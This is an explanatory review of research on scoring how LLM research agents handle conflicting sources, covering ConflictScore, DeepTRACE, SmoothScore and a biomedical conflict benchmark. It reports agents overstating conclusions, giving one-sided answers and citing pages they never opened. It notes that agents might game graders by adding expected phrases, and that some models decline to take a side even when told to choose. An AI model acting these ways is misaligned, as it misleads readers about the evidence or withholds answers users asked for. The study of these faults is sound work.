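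## Counting sources for and against each claim with ConflictScore

Most questions have no expert review to compare a summary with, so testers often check the summary against its own sources. A common method is to split the summary into minimal factual statements, called atomic claims, and look for support for each one. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to short LLM-written biographies, using Wikipedia as the source. Its score is the share of atomic claims that the source supports. ChatGPT scored 58%. About 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts, which a check of whole sentences would have hidden.

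FActScore assumes that the source material does not contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies partly for that reason, and they warn that the score does not suit debatable claims or sources that often conflict. In the five-trial example, a checker that accepts any supporting source would give full marks to both "the drug works", which trial A supports, and "the drug does not work", which trial D supports.

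Conflicts of this kind are common on the web. In *Benchmarking LLM's Capability in Reasoning over Conflicting Web References*, Yuan, Kong and colleagues (2026) collected 1,814 real questions with about ten web passages each, and found explicit contradictions among the passages for 57.2% of the questions. They built the collection to study conflict, so ordinary searches may turn up less of it.

### From a response to two scores

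Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, keep the sources separate. An LLM splits a response into atomic claims, compares each claim with each document, and labels the document as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. Two scores summarise the labels:

CS-C = claims with at least one supporting and one contradicting document / all claims

CS-R = (1/N) × Σ [ contradicting documents / (supporting + contradicting documents) ]

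The sum runs over all N claims. CS-C is the share of claims on which the sources conflict, and CS-R is the average share of relevant documents that contradict a claim. Lower is better for both. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a response contains six claims, each with at least one supporting document, so its FActScore is a perfect 1.0. Four of the claims also have a contradicting document, so its CS-C is 0.67. Its CS-R is 0.38.

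Trials A, B and C support the claim "the drug works", and trials D and E contradict it. This is the only claim, and it is conflicted, so CS-C is 1. CS-R is 2/5, or 0.40.

A qualified version might read "the drug reduced admissions in three small trials but not in the two largest". Liu and colleagues tell the labeller to count a document as supporting a claim if it supports any part of it, a rule meant to reward this kind of wording. Trials A, B and C support the first half of the sentence, D and E support the second half, and no trial contradicts it, so both scores fall to 0. Removing the rule hardly changed their results on 100 test items, but those items came from short questions and mostly made a single assertion, so there were few qualified claims for the rule to affect.

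The two scores need to be read together because CS-C misses claims that every source contradicts. Such a claim is not "conflicted", so its CS-C would be 0, while its CS-R would be 1. Neither score penalises over-hedging. "The drug may or may not reduce admissions" would score 0 on both, because every trial supports part of it, yet it gives the reader neither the direction nor the size of the effect.

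### How accurate the labels are

To test the labelling, Liu and colleagues assembled ConflictBench, a set of 2,293 claims with documents, of which 1,280 have conflicting evidence. Gemini 3.5 Flash had to detect whether each claim had at least one document for it and one against it. Of the claims it flagged, 98.0% were conflicted, and it flagged 90.1% of the conflicted claims, which gives an F1 of 0.939. GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 did about as well, at 0.933 and 0.937.

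Much of this test is easier than labelling real research. More than half of the items come from datasets in which people or models altered documents to create contradictions, for example by changing the year a university was founded. Another 651 involve ambiguous names or questions. In both groups, an item without a conflict has a claim, one supporting document and two random documents on other topics, which a labeller can easily dismiss as irrelevant.

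Only 434 items come from real disagreements on the web, and 79 of those have no conflict. Gemini 3.5 Flash wrongly flagged 13 of the 79 as conflicts, and Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged 23. Gemini's F1 on the 434 items was 0.949, but a program that always answered "conflict" would score 0.90. The correct answers also depend on other models. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) collected the pages for *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, had two LLMs label each page's position, and kept only the pages where the two labels agreed.

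False alarms matter because a single wrong "contradicts" label makes an agreed claim count as conflicted. A labeller that makes this mistake on 2% of supporting documents would flag about 17% of claims that have nine supporting documents and none against.

Liu and colleagues inspected 50 of the errors and traced 28 to wrong or outdated answers in the original datasets, so the score probably understates the labeller's accuracy somewhat. Another 11 involved documents that contradict themselves. One page on whether cats understand human emotions describes research suggesting that they can, then concludes that no scientific evidence supports the idea. Six of the remaining errors were faulty inferences, and in the other five the labeller confused people or things with similar names.

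ConflictBench tests whether the labeller can find a conflict, but not whether CS-C or CS-R matches an expert's view of how well a whole report handles the evidence. It also has few cases like trial D, whose interval runs from a 10% reduction in admissions to a 23% increase. That result contradicts the 30% reduction in the small trials but is compatible with a small benefit. A labeller with three categories has to call it either a contradiction or something weaker, and the choice changes both scores.

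### Asking models to be balanced

Liu and colleagues then used the scores to test whether instructions could make reports more balanced. They took 100 of Wan and colleagues' disputed questions, which include "Are antidepressants more effective than placebo?" and "Do older people need less sleep?" For each, they gave a model the conflicting pages and asked it for a report of up to three paragraphs on the main subject.

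The plain prompt did not mention disagreement. The balanced prompt included instructions to hedge and consider all perspectives. The strictest prompt's rules included making definite claims only when several documents consistently supported them, attributing information to its source and acknowledging conflicting views.

| Model | Plain: CS-C (CS-R) | Balanced: CS-C (CS-R) | Strictest: CS-C (CS-R) |
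|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.513 (0.146) | 0.504 (0.142) | 0.502 (0.141) |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.527 (0.152) | 0.510 (0.145) | 0.512 (0.146) |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.539 (0.171) | 0.520 (0.164) | 0.558 (0.185) |

The instructions barely helped, and the strictest prompt made Qwen3-32B's scores worse. With only 100 reports per prompt and no margins of error, differences of one or two hundredths could easily be due to chance. Liu wrote in a March blog post, *ConflictScore* (2026), that models told to hedge often still "collapse" to a single stance. In the June paper, Liu and colleagues call the results "suggestive rather than conclusive".

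They suspect that the way they split claims hid some of the improvement. Prompting for attribution encourages sentences like "A finds X; B finds Y". When such a sentence is split into two claims, each seems one-sided, even though the report as a whole is balanced. Suppose the model splits the qualified sentence about the five trials into "small trials found that the drug works" and "large trials found that it does not", and the labeller judges only whether the drug works. Three trials then support the first claim and two contradict it, while two support the second and three contradict it. CS-C is 1, and CS-R is the average of 0.40 and 0.60, or 0.50. The balanced sentence, which scored 0 when kept whole, now scores worse than the flat claim that the drug works.

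The table therefore cannot show whether the models ignored the instructions or followed them in a way that worsened their scores. The low CS-R values suggest that the models were not siding with minority views. For GPT-5.4 Mini with the plain prompt, they imply that only about 28% of the relevant documents contradicted a typical conflicted claim. Some of these claims may have needed a qualification, but others may have stated what most sources agreed on.

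A different prompt had a much larger effect in an earlier test that judged each response as a whole. For *DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), annotators sorted 458 questions by whether and why their search results disagreed. When some pages are outdated, the response should give the latest figure, but when opinions or research findings conflict, it should describe the different views neutrally. With an ordinary prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash in "thinking" mode responded appropriately to only 36.2% of the 115 questions with conflicting opinions or findings. That rose to 73.3% when it had to name the type of conflict before answering.

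An LLM judge decided whether each response was appropriate, and it agreed with human judgements on 89 of 100 examples. The share of appropriate responses rose by only 9 percentage points on average across all question types and six models. On questions where the sources agreed, it fell from 78.4% to 74.7%, and the most common fault was needless hedging. Cattan and colleagues used different models and questions from Liu and colleagues, so the better result may come from the prompt, the measure or both. A fair comparison would score the same reports claim by claim and as a whole.

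Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Factual Yet One-Sided* that no prompt can make up for evidence the model never receives. They added accurate but one-sided documents to the sources for 210 controversial questions, which pushed models' answers towards that side. Their remedy selects two supporting documents, two opposing ones and one neutral one, and adds an instruction to avoid bias. On a scale from −1 (every answer opposes) to +1 (every answer supports), it moved the average answer closer to zero by 0.106 to 0.350.

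Individual answers can be one-sided even when their average is near zero. A fixed quota of sources from each side also works poorly for research findings. If nine good trials found a benefit and two found none, choosing two from each side would make settled evidence look evenly divided.

### Returning the conflicts to the model

ConflictScore can also give a model feedback on its answers. Liu and colleagues tested this by having a model answer a question from ten retrieved documents, label the conflicts in its answer, and then answer again using those labels. The prompt for the second answer instructs the model to consider which sources are most reliable and not simply follow the majority.

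The test used TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions on which people often hold false beliefs. As a control, Liu and colleagues added a warning about conflicting documents to the original prompt, but included no labels or second attempt. The last two columns cover only questions where ConflictScore had detected a conflict.

| Model | Accuracy, plain retrieval | Accuracy, prompt-only control | Accuracy, conflict feedback | Wrong answers corrected | Correct answers made wrong |
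|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 84.85% | 86.78% | 88.96% | 37 of 50 (74.00%) | 5 of 171 (2.92%) |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 84.21% | 84.47% | 85.24% | 16 of 43 (37.21%) | 8 of 207 (3.86%) |
| gpt-oss-20b | 82.60% | 83.87% | 85.03% | 25 of 39 (64.10%) | 7 of 182 (3.85%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 80.87% | 82.33% | 83.16% | 20 of 41 (48.78%) | 3 of 184 (1.63%) |

Every model improved, but all except Gemini beat the control by only about one percentage point. The harm rates in the last column look small partly because most of the original answers were correct. GPT-4.1 mini corrected 16 answers but made 8 correct ones wrong, which canceled half of its gain.

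Unlike the control, feedback also gave the models a second attempt and a hint that their first answer might be wrong. Either could help even if the conflict labels were useless. A better control would ask the models to reconsider the same questions without showing them any labels.

Even a larger gain would be weak evidence about summaries. Liu and colleagues used the version of TruthfulQA in which a model chooses between one correct answer and one incorrect one. *New improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* explains that the incorrect answers were chosen to match common misconceptions, and it stresses that the benchmark covers "only a narrow aspect of truthfulness". Higher accuracy on it usually means that a model is better at picking the correct answer from a pair. The writer of a summary of mixed evidence has no such pair to choose from, and must decide how firmly to state a conclusion and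 which disagreements to mention.

Occasionally the correct option in a multiple-choice test is a qualified answer. When asked for "the biggest university in the country", one model first chose the University of Phoenix. After feedback, it switched to "It depends on which country you are in" because the documents used different definitions. A good summary needs this kind of qualification, but a summariser has to write it rather than select it from a list. Liu and colleagues also show a written answer about internet security that became more balanced after feedback, but a single example cannot show how often that happens.

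### When every source counts once

Feedback made one answer worse because most of the documents were misleading. Asked whether it is illegal to chew gum in Singapore, the model first answered correctly that only importing and selling gum are illegal. After feedback, it switched to the wrong answer because several seemingly authoritative pages described chewing as illegal too, despite the instruction not to follow the majority.

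ConflictScore gives a careful trial and an unreliable website the same weight, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. In the five-trial example, CS-R is 0.40 for "the drug works" and 0.60 for "the drug does not work", so the score favours the majority of trials, as vote counting does. If the trials were weighted in proportion to their precision, the two large ones would have 69% of the weight, and CS-R would be 0.69 for "the drug works" and 0.31 for "the drug does not work".

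Adding weights to the formula is easy, but a tester would need a reliable way to set them. When Liu and colleagues asked a model to assess each document's trustworthiness before answering again, gpt-oss-20b's accuracy rose only from 85.03% to 85.19%. Wan and colleagues' results suggest caution about leaving this to a model. The older models they tested favoured pages closely relevant to the question and largely ignored whether a page cited scientific references. Adding a line saying the text was about the question made the models agree with a page more often.

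Better weights would still not show why a source contradicts a claim. A trial might have found no effect, studied different patients or measured a different outcome, and the claim would need a different qualification in each case. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) make a similar objection to counting documents and instead grade how far each claim overstates its evidence.

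The method is also slow for long reports because it compares every claim with every document. A report with 30 claims and 20 documents needs 600 comparisons. Giving the labeller all the documents at once is faster, but Liu and colleagues warn that models then tend to merge or overlook contradictory details.

### One-sided answers to debate questions

A simpler test checks only whether an answer presents both sides. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) put 168 debate questions to nine public search and research systems in August 2025. The questions came from ProCon, a website that sets out arguments for and against contentious positions. An LLM labelled each statement in the answers as agreeing with the position implied by the question, disagreeing with it, or neutral.

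An answer is one-sided if it lacks either agreeing or disagreeing statements. A one-sided answer is overconfident if an LLM judge gives its tone the highest of five confidence ratings. On 100 answers, the judge's ratings correlated at 0.72 with those of human annotators.

| System | One-sided | Overconfident | Statements per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 54.7% | 15.2% | 141.6 |
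| YouChat deep research | 63.1% | 19.6% | 52.7 |
| Perplexity deep research | 63.1% | 5.6% | 30.1 |
| GPT-5 web search | 69.7% | 16.4% | 34.9 |
| Gemini deep research | 80.1% | 11.2% | 23.9 |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8% | 0.0% | 36.7 |

Perplexity's ordinary search did worse than its deep research, giving one-sided answers to over 83% of the debate questions and using a very confident tone in more than 90%. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues conclude that deep research reduces overconfidence but leaves most answers one-sided. The low overconfidence figures can mislead because they count a one-sided answer only if it received the top confidence rating. Copilot's figure is zero because its one-sided answers were all more measured in tone.

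Longer answers have an advantage on this measure because a single opposing statement is enough to pass. GPT-5's deep research reports contained far more statements than any other system's answers and were one-sided least often. Length does not fully explain the differences between systems, since Copilot and GPT-5 web search wrote answers of similar length but differed by 25 percentage points in how often they were one-sided.

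Many of the questions also invite one side of the argument. When Narayanan Venkit and colleagues asked GPT-5 deep research "why should we ban bottled water?", it mostly gave reasons for a ban, and when they asked why we should not, it mostly gave reasons against one. Two people with opposite views would both come away more certain. But such questions in a sense ask for a one-sided answer, so these rates probably overstate how one-sided the systems would be on a neutral question such as "Should we ban bottled water?"

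DeepTRACE's one-sidedness measure and ConflictScore fail in different situations. Suppose a research agent finds only trials A, B and C, misses the two that showed no benefit, and writes that the drug works. ConflictScore gives the report a perfect 0 because none of the sources the agent found contradicts it, whereas DeepTRACE would flag it as one-sided. If all five trials had found a clear benefit, DeepTRACE would still flag the same report, and ConflictScore would rightly pass it. Now suppose the agent finds all five trials, mentions in passing that two showed no benefit, and still concludes that the drug cuts admissions by 30%. DeepTRACE would miss this overstatement, and so would ConflictScore if its labeller kept the conclusion and its exception together as one claim.

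## Grading overstated conclusions in research reports with SmoothScore

A report can mention the opposing studies and still draw too strong a conclusion. To catch this, a tester has to grade the conclusion itself against the evidence. In SmoothScore, which Singha Roy and colleagues published in October 2026, an LLM judge grades each main conclusion of a research agent's report from 1 (faithful to the cited documents) to 5 (fundamentally misleading).

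The judge counts a claim as smoothed only if the cited evidence contains disagreement, uncertainty or conditions that matter to the claim, the claim leaves them out, and the resulting conclusion is broader, more certain or more decisive than the evidence warrants. Firm claims based on firm evidence and claims that omit only minor details are therefore not smoothed. The judge must ignore writing quality and the report's coverage of the topic, and may not use outside knowledge.

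### Following one claim to its grade

One test question was whether reinforcement learning (RL) would become the mainstream way to improve reasoning models after the success of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model. RL trains a model by rewarding good outputs. The rewards are "verifiable" when a program can check the output, such as the answer to a maths problem.

The pipeline first uses GPT-5-mini to extract a report's main conclusions, usually four to eight, in the report's own words. In this case, one conclusion was that RL, especially with verifiable rewards, "will become a mainstream component of reasoning-model training". GPT-5-mini must also include any hedge or exception that appears in the same sentence as the conclusion or in the next one. This avoids splitting a balanced sentence into two one-sided claims, as ConflictScore can do. But the extract leaves out caveats that appear only in a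 later section on limitations, so a conclusion can get a bad grade even though the report qualifies it elsewhere.

The pipeline then retrieves the full text of the documents the report cites, and two agents read each one. One looks for evidence that supports the claim, and the other looks for anything a sceptic could cite against it. For the RL claim, they found 61 supporting items and 77 countervailing ones. One supporting item was that RL had raised a DeepSeek model's score on a maths competition from 15.6% to 77.9%. One countervailing item was that another team had built a strong reasoning model with only 1,000 training examples and no RL. The sceptical agent also tags each item to separate findings that contradict the claim from those that confirm a limitation already stated in it or show the success of a rival method it doesn't exclude.

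Next, the pipeline identifies the aspects of the claim that the documents discuss, an approach Singha Roy and colleagues took from *Beyond True or False* (Kargupta, Tian and Han, 2025). GPT-5-mini proposes aspects for each document, then merges the duplicates. The RL claim had three aspects: how well the method works and on which tasks, how much it depends on a reliable checker, and how practical it is. The pipeline then sorts the evidence under these headings and their subheadings. Supporting items outnumbered countervailing ones under only one subheading, tasks with objectively checkable answers (31 to 9). A single total for and against would hide this limit on the claim's scope.

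Finally, GPT-5 reads the sorted evidence and grades the claim on this scale:

| Grade | Meaning | Smallest repair needed | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reasonable compression | None | Nothing counts against the claim beyond what its wording allows |
| 2 | Minor nuance lost | Add a caveat | Opposing evidence is narrower, less direct or less consistent than the support |
| 3 | Important qualification missing | Change the scope, certainty or comparison | Opposing evidence is as direct and broad as the support |
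| 4 | Major distortion | Narrow the conclusion substantially or call it mixed | Opposing evidence outweighs the support, or the question is truly two-sided |
| 5 | Fundamentally misleading | Replace the conclusion | The evidence never establishes the conclusion, or establishes a different one |

The RL claim got a 2. The claim was that RL is "a mainstream component", not the only method, so the success of other methods did not refute it. The larger number of countervailing items did not matter, because the judge is not allowed to infer the balance of evidence from the number of items. This rule prevents vote counting, but the judge still has to decide how much weight to give each finding.

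Singha Roy and colleagues count a claim as materially smoothed if its grade is 3 or higher, so their main results depend on the line between 2 and 3. That line is not very clear. GPT-5 wrote that the RL claim "largely holds but needs an explicit limitation", which is close to the description of a 3. The prompt is also inconsistent, with an early instruction to base the grade on the smallest repair and a later statement that the repairs "are not the test".

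Suppose a report in the five-trial example concludes that the drug cuts admissions by about 30% and mentions the two large trials only in passing, several paragraphs earlier. The supporting agent would find trials A, B and C, and the sceptical agent would find D and E. If the judge recognised that the two large trials deserve most of the weight, it would probably give a 4. ConflictScore and DeepTRACE could both miss this overstatement.

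The method needs many model calls because it runs three prompts on every pair of claim and document. On one dataset, the reports by Google's Gemini Deep Research drew on an average of 39 documents, so six conclusions from such a report would need about 700 calls before grading began.

### Scores for seven systems

Singha Roy and colleagues took their questions from four existing benchmarks. More than half came from *ResearcherBench*, for which Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) collected 65 open questions about AI research from laboratory discussions, interviews and forums. Another 25 came from ScholarQA-CS2, the set of computer science questions that Hwang and colleagues tested. Eighteen came from DeepResearch Bench II, which has 132 tasks in 22 fields according to the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), and 17 came from *ResearchRubrics* (2025), which has expert-written grading criteria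 for about 100 prompts. From these last two, Singha Roy and colleagues kept only questions that had no single right answer and required synthesizing a body of literature.

At least 90 of the 125 questions therefore concern AI or computer science, where researchers can rarely consult anything like a Cochrane review. The results may not carry over to medicine or to simpler questions with settled answers.

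The seven systems were GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 from Anthropic, Gemini Deep Research, and two smaller open systems, DR Tulu and QUEST. Mean grades ranged from 1.66 to 3.27. Gemini Deep Research did worst, with 85% to 93% of its conclusions graded 3 or above, depending on the dataset. The two GPT-5.6 systems had between 22.7% and 31.6% of theirs graded that high, and Claude Sonnet 5 had 61% on the ResearcherBench questions.

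Gemini also wrote the longest reports, typically about 4,900 words on ResearcherBench compared with 1,300 to 2,100 for the others. Across combinations of system and dataset, mean grades rose with the number of cited documents (correlation 0.59), possibly because more documents give the sceptical agent more to object to. Within each system, however, reports that cited more documents did not consistently get worse grades, and longer reports got only slightly worse ones. The differences between systems therefore probably have other causes.

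### Three recurring patterns

Singha Roy and colleagues describe three patterns that recur across systems. The first example comes from a report on making large AI models faster.

**Unsupported composition** joins separate findings into a conclusion that no source tested. The report recommended three techniques for cutting a model's running costs and claimed that using them together "ensures" that very large models stay fast. Each had reduced costs in some settings, but none of the evidence covered all three together, and each can add delays. The claim got a 3. This mistake is less likely in a summary of a single study, which has no findings from other studies to combine.

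**Scope expansion** means dropping the conditions under which a result held, as the models also did when summarising single papers. The judge gave a 4 to one report's claim that a type of image-recognition model needs "substantially fewer parameters" and is less prone to overfitting, which means learning training examples too closely to handle new ones. The sources described lower training costs in particular comparisons, but also reported that these models often have at least as many parameters as their rivals and can overfit badly when data is scarce.

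**Premature closure** means presenting an open problem as solved. A report on training medical AI across hospitals without sharing patient records claimed that one method "fundamentally resolves" the problem of differences between the hospitals' data while "strictly preserving" privacy. The evidence showed that the method reduces both problems, but performance still falls as the differences grow, and attacks on privacy remain possible. The judge gave the claim a 5. A more lenient reader might have given it a 4 or even a 3 because the method helps.

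Singha Roy and colleagues also noticed more smoothing when a user asked which of two approaches "appears more promising and why", which pushes the agent to pick a winner and defend it. Requests for an overview of a topic had a similar effect, because agents tended to generalise from one finding to the whole topic. These observations come from examples, not from an experiment that varied the question's wording.

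### Citing pages without opening them

An agent can't report a caveat it never saw. Singha Roy and colleagues therefore checked how often each system had opened the pages it cited:

| System | Cited pages opened, ResearcherBench | Range across the four datasets |
|---|---|---|
| QUEST | 73.8% | 29.4% to 73.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.7% | 16.1% to 30.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.2% | 8.9% to 19.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.3% | 1.1% to 3.5% |
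| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.9% | 0.2% to 2.3% |
| DR Tulu | 0.5% | 0% to 0.5% |
| Gemini Deep Research | Not observable | Not observable |

In 45 of its 65 ResearcherBench reports, Luna opened none of the pages it cited. It worked mostly from search snippets with a median length of 585 characters, or roughly 100 words. SmoothScore compares Luna's claims with the full documents, so a claim can be faithful to everything it read and still get a bad grade. That is fair to the reader, who will assume the agent read its sources.

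The figures for the two Claude models are harder to interpret because Anthropic's search tool encrypts the page content it returns. Singha Roy and colleagues could therefore count only the separate requests for a full page. Sonnet 5 made such requests for 34 of the 1,458 pages it cited, but it may have read much more of those pages through its searches.

Opening pages does not guarantee a careful report either. QUEST opened the most pages but still smoothed heavily. It never receives a page's raw text, because another model reads the page and returns extracts that match QUEST's request. An agent that requests evidence of a benefit may therefore miss exceptions further down the page.

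### Giving agents the documents and instructions

To test whether reading the sources would help, Singha Roy and colleagues had Luna and Sonnet 5 write new reports on 61 of the ResearcherBench questions. In one setup, the agent received the full text of the documents its original report had cited and could not search the web. In another, it searched as before but was also told to state the conditions behind each result, point out disagreements, avoid combining findings into a stronger claim, use conclusive language only when the sources clearly warranted it, and say when the sources did not support a conclusion. A final setup combined the documents and the instructions.

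| Condition | Luna: mean grade | Luna: graded 3 or above | Sonnet 5: mean grade | Sonnet 5: graded 3 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original web search | 1.95 | 29% | 2.54 | 61% |
| Instructions only | 1.88 | 26% | 2.23 | 44% |
| Full documents only | 1.80 | 23% | 2.38 | 51% |
| Documents and instructions | 1.52 | 12% | 1.78 | 25% |

Each change helped Luna only a little on its own, and the effect of the instructions was small enough that it could be due to chance. Sonnet 5 gained more from the instructions, which cut its share of materially smoothed claims by more than a quarter. Using both changes together reduced the share by more than the sum of their separate effects. For Luna, the combined reduction was 17 percentage points, compared with a sum of about 10. For Sonnet 5, it was 36 points, compared with a sum of 27. This may be because an agent can follow an instruction to state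 the conditions behind a result only if it has read the part of the document that describes them.

One of the improved conclusions recommended a layered set of technical protections for training medical AI on data from several hospitals. The original version and the one written from documents alone both got a 3. The version Luna wrote with the instructions added got a 1. In it, Luna still recommended the layered approach but wrote that the documents did not support claiming that it removes the technical or legal barriers entirely.

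The size of the improvement is less certain than these figures imply, because the instructions closely match the faults that SmoothScore measures. The warning against combining findings targets unsupported composition, the rule about conditions targets scope expansion, and the rule about conclusive language targets premature closure. The same automated pipeline then graded the new reports, so an agent could have learned to raise its score by adding the expected phrases. Singha Roy and colleagues report no human grades for this experiment that could rule this out.

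The remedy also requires a lot of reading. The documents behind a ResearcherBench report totaled about 117,000 tokens for Luna and 324,000 for Sonnet 5.

### Revising reports with extracted evidence

The evidence SmoothScore collects is much shorter, at about 11,000 tokens for Luna's reports and 65,000 for Sonnet 5's. Singha Roy and colleagues tested whether this evidence was useful by asking the two models to revise their ResearcherBench reports without searching again. GPT-5 then scored the drafts and revisions against Xu and colleagues' rubrics, which list the points experts think a good answer should contain.

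| Material given for the revision | Luna: change from 68.3 | Sonnet 5: change from 64.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | +0.4 | +1.1 |
| All cited documents | +4.1 | +9.7 |
| Evidence collected by SmoothScore | +4.4 | +12.0 |

The extracted evidence did at least as well as the full documents with a tenth to a fifth of the text. Revising without new material made the reports about 1.5 times as long but hardly raised their scores, so extra length alone does not explain the gains. Still, the best revisions were two to three times as long as the drafts, and longer reports have more room for the experts' points.

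Scores under these rubrics depend on covering Xu and colleagues' "key insights", not on appropriate caution. A revised report could therefore cover more of the listed points and still overstate every one. Someone would have to grade the revised reports' conclusions, preferably by hand, to find out whether the extracted evidence reduces smoothing.

### How far the grades agree with human readers

Two of the paper's authors independently graded 73 claims from three of the systems, without knowing which system had written each claim. GPT-5 gave the same grade as the first annotator 56% of the time, and the two annotators matched each other 58% of the time. GPT-5 was within one point of the first annotator on 93% of claims, and the two annotators were within one point of each other on 96%. But a one-point difference can separate a minor omission from a material one.

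The first annotator confirmed 62% of the claims that GPT-5 graded 3 or above, which is a more useful figure. The annotator judged the other 38% faithful or in need of only a small caveat. The two annotators' agreement on which claims belonged at 3 or above was moderate (a kappa of 0.62), so some of these cases are matters of opinion. Both annotators also knew what the measure was supposed to detect. Independent experts in each question's subject would provide a stricter test.

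The choice of judge affects the grades more than these agreement figures suggest. The table shows the mean grade that each judge gave to the claims from each system:

| Judge | GPT-5.6 Luna | DR Tulu | Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| First human annotator | 1.96 | 2.16 | 2.71 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 2.60 | 3.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.33 | 2.96 | 3.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.88 | 3.32 | 4.42 |

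All four ranked the systems in the same order, which is good evidence that Gemini Deep Research overstates more than Luna does. But the annotator put the gap between those two systems at 0.75 points, while GPT-5 put it at 1.33. GPT-5 was also more lenient than the annotator towards Luna, another OpenAI model, and harsher towards the other two. This might reflect a preference for writing from its own model family, although 73 claims are too few to be sure. The annotators graded no claims from Sonnet 5, which improved the most in the remedy experiment, so its scores have not been validated against human grades.

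The percentages of smoothed claims depend even more on the judge. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 had graded all the reports, far more claims would probably have received a 3 or above. LLM judges also disagreed about overclaiming in *K-Bench* (2026), which had three of them assess 1,602 attempts by AI agents at real scientific requests. At least one judge found overclaiming in 54.4% of the attempts, but all three found it in only 12.9%. SmoothScore is therefore more reliable for ranking systems than for estimating how many of their conclusions are overstated.

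### Evidence the agent never found

Like ConflictScore, SmoothScore cannot detect that an agent missed trials D and E, because it treats the documents a report cites as all the evidence. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how far a search can skew the evidence by missing studies. It uses 200 questions from medical systematic reviews, with 3,169 candidate studies, each scored from −1 to +1 by the direction and strength of its result.

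Two open models each searched the same set of studies for four rounds, with the results listed in different orders. The average score of the studies a model read changed by 0.24 when the supporting studies came first instead of the opposing ones. A report could accurately describe the studies the model read and still reach a different conclusion depending on which studies the search engine listed first.

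Xiao and colleagues propose a correction that predicts the score of every candidate study, including those the agent never opened, and then adjusts for how likely the agent was to select the ones it did open. This reduced the effect of order to 0.15 and the average error from 0.174 to 0.158. The correction needs a fixed list of candidate studies and a record of the agent's selection probabilities, which commercial research agents do not provide. In these tests it gave every study equal weight, so in the five-trial example the average across the full set would still favour the small trials. Xiao and colleagues note that a tester could set quality weights in advance.

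### No human baseline and no penalty for over-hedging

Singha Roy and colleagues did not grade any reports written by people, so SmoothScore's results support comparisons between AI systems, but not the claim that AI systems smooth more than human reviewers do. Human experts also simplify when they answer broad questions, and some of their conclusions would surely get a 3. Peters and Chin-Yee could show that LLMs generalise more than experts because they had expert summaries of the same articles. *RIGOURATE* (2026) measures overstatement in papers from machine-learning conferences, but on a different scale, so its scores cannot serve as the missing human baseline.

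Like ConflictScore, the grading scale does not penalise over-hedging. "The drug's effect on admissions may vary between trials" would get a 1, since nothing in the evidence contradicts it. The extraction step might skip such a sentence, because it is meant to extract conclusions specific enough to check. The sentence would then be left out of the average, and the report would still get no penalty for vagueness.

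This matters for the remedy experiment, in which a vaguer report would have scored better. Singha Roy and colleagues argue that the improvement does not come from shorter or emptier reports, because the new reports were longer and contained only slightly fewer conclusions. With both documents and instructions, however, the number of extracted conclusions fell by 9% to 10% while the reports grew by 30% to 40%, so conclusions per page fell by about a third. The extra text may be useful explanation, or it may bury the answer in qualifications.

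One of the paper's examples could show either an improvement or over-hedging. The question was how an AI system can keep learning without losing what it already knows. Luna's original report recommended "soft and probabilistic" protection for old knowledge and advised against permanently freezing parts of the model. It got a 4 because there was also good evidence for freezing. The new version listed freezing, soft protection and other methods as options, and got a 1. Singha Roy and colleagues write that the central takeaway stayed the same, but the original chose between methods and the new version did not. The change is an improvement if the evidence favours no method, but if it favours one, the new version is over-hedged and still gets the best possible grade.

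Zyskind used a fairer test in his study of how models describe earlier research. He altered questions that published papers had answered, so that some papers still came close to answering the new version and others did not. When the models checked the papers separately, they withdrew 120 of 138 claims that had overstated a paper's coverage and kept 230 of 245 that were correct. The correct claims they kept showed that the check was not simply making the models more cautious. A test of the calibration instructions could likewise include questions on which the evidence clearly favours one answer, and count how often the agent still gives it.

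## When models hedge although one side is better supported

A vague conclusion can get SmoothScore's best possible grade, so measuring over-hedging requires a test in which declining to answer can count as an error. Zhang, Ma and colleagues built such a test in *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts* (2026), using 3,602 questions about biology and medicine. Each question comes with two to four abstracts from the biomedical index PubMed and a reference answer that two reviewers approved. When the abstracts truly conflicted, most of the eight LLMs they tested usually declined to take a side, even when told to choose one.

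### Four states of the evidence

Zhang and colleagues sort the questions by how the abstracts relate to one another:

| State | Questions | Example | Proper answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compatible | 1,440 | How is the drug interferon associated with a low white-cell count? It is linked to low counts, and adding a second drug reduces the risk. | Combine the findings |
| Apparent conflict | 901 | How does oxidised LDL, a form of "bad" cholesterol, affect a protein involved in cell death? Muscle cells from the human aorta release more of it, but a study of another cell type points the other way. | Give the conclusion for the cells in question |
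| Substantive conflict | 780 | What is the relationship between ANP, a heart hormone, and renin, a kidney enzyme that helps raise blood pressure? Some rat studies found that ANP stimulates renin, and others that it inhibits it. | Choose one conclusion and give the opposing findings as limitations |
| Insufficient evidence | 481 | How does sodium affect the hormone prolactin? The abstracts cover only prolactin's effect on sodium. | Say that the evidence does not answer the question |

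The two kinds of conflict differ in whether the abstracts explain the disagreement. If the abstracts report conditions that account for it, such as different cell types, the conflict is only apparent.

### Recognising, answering and agreeing

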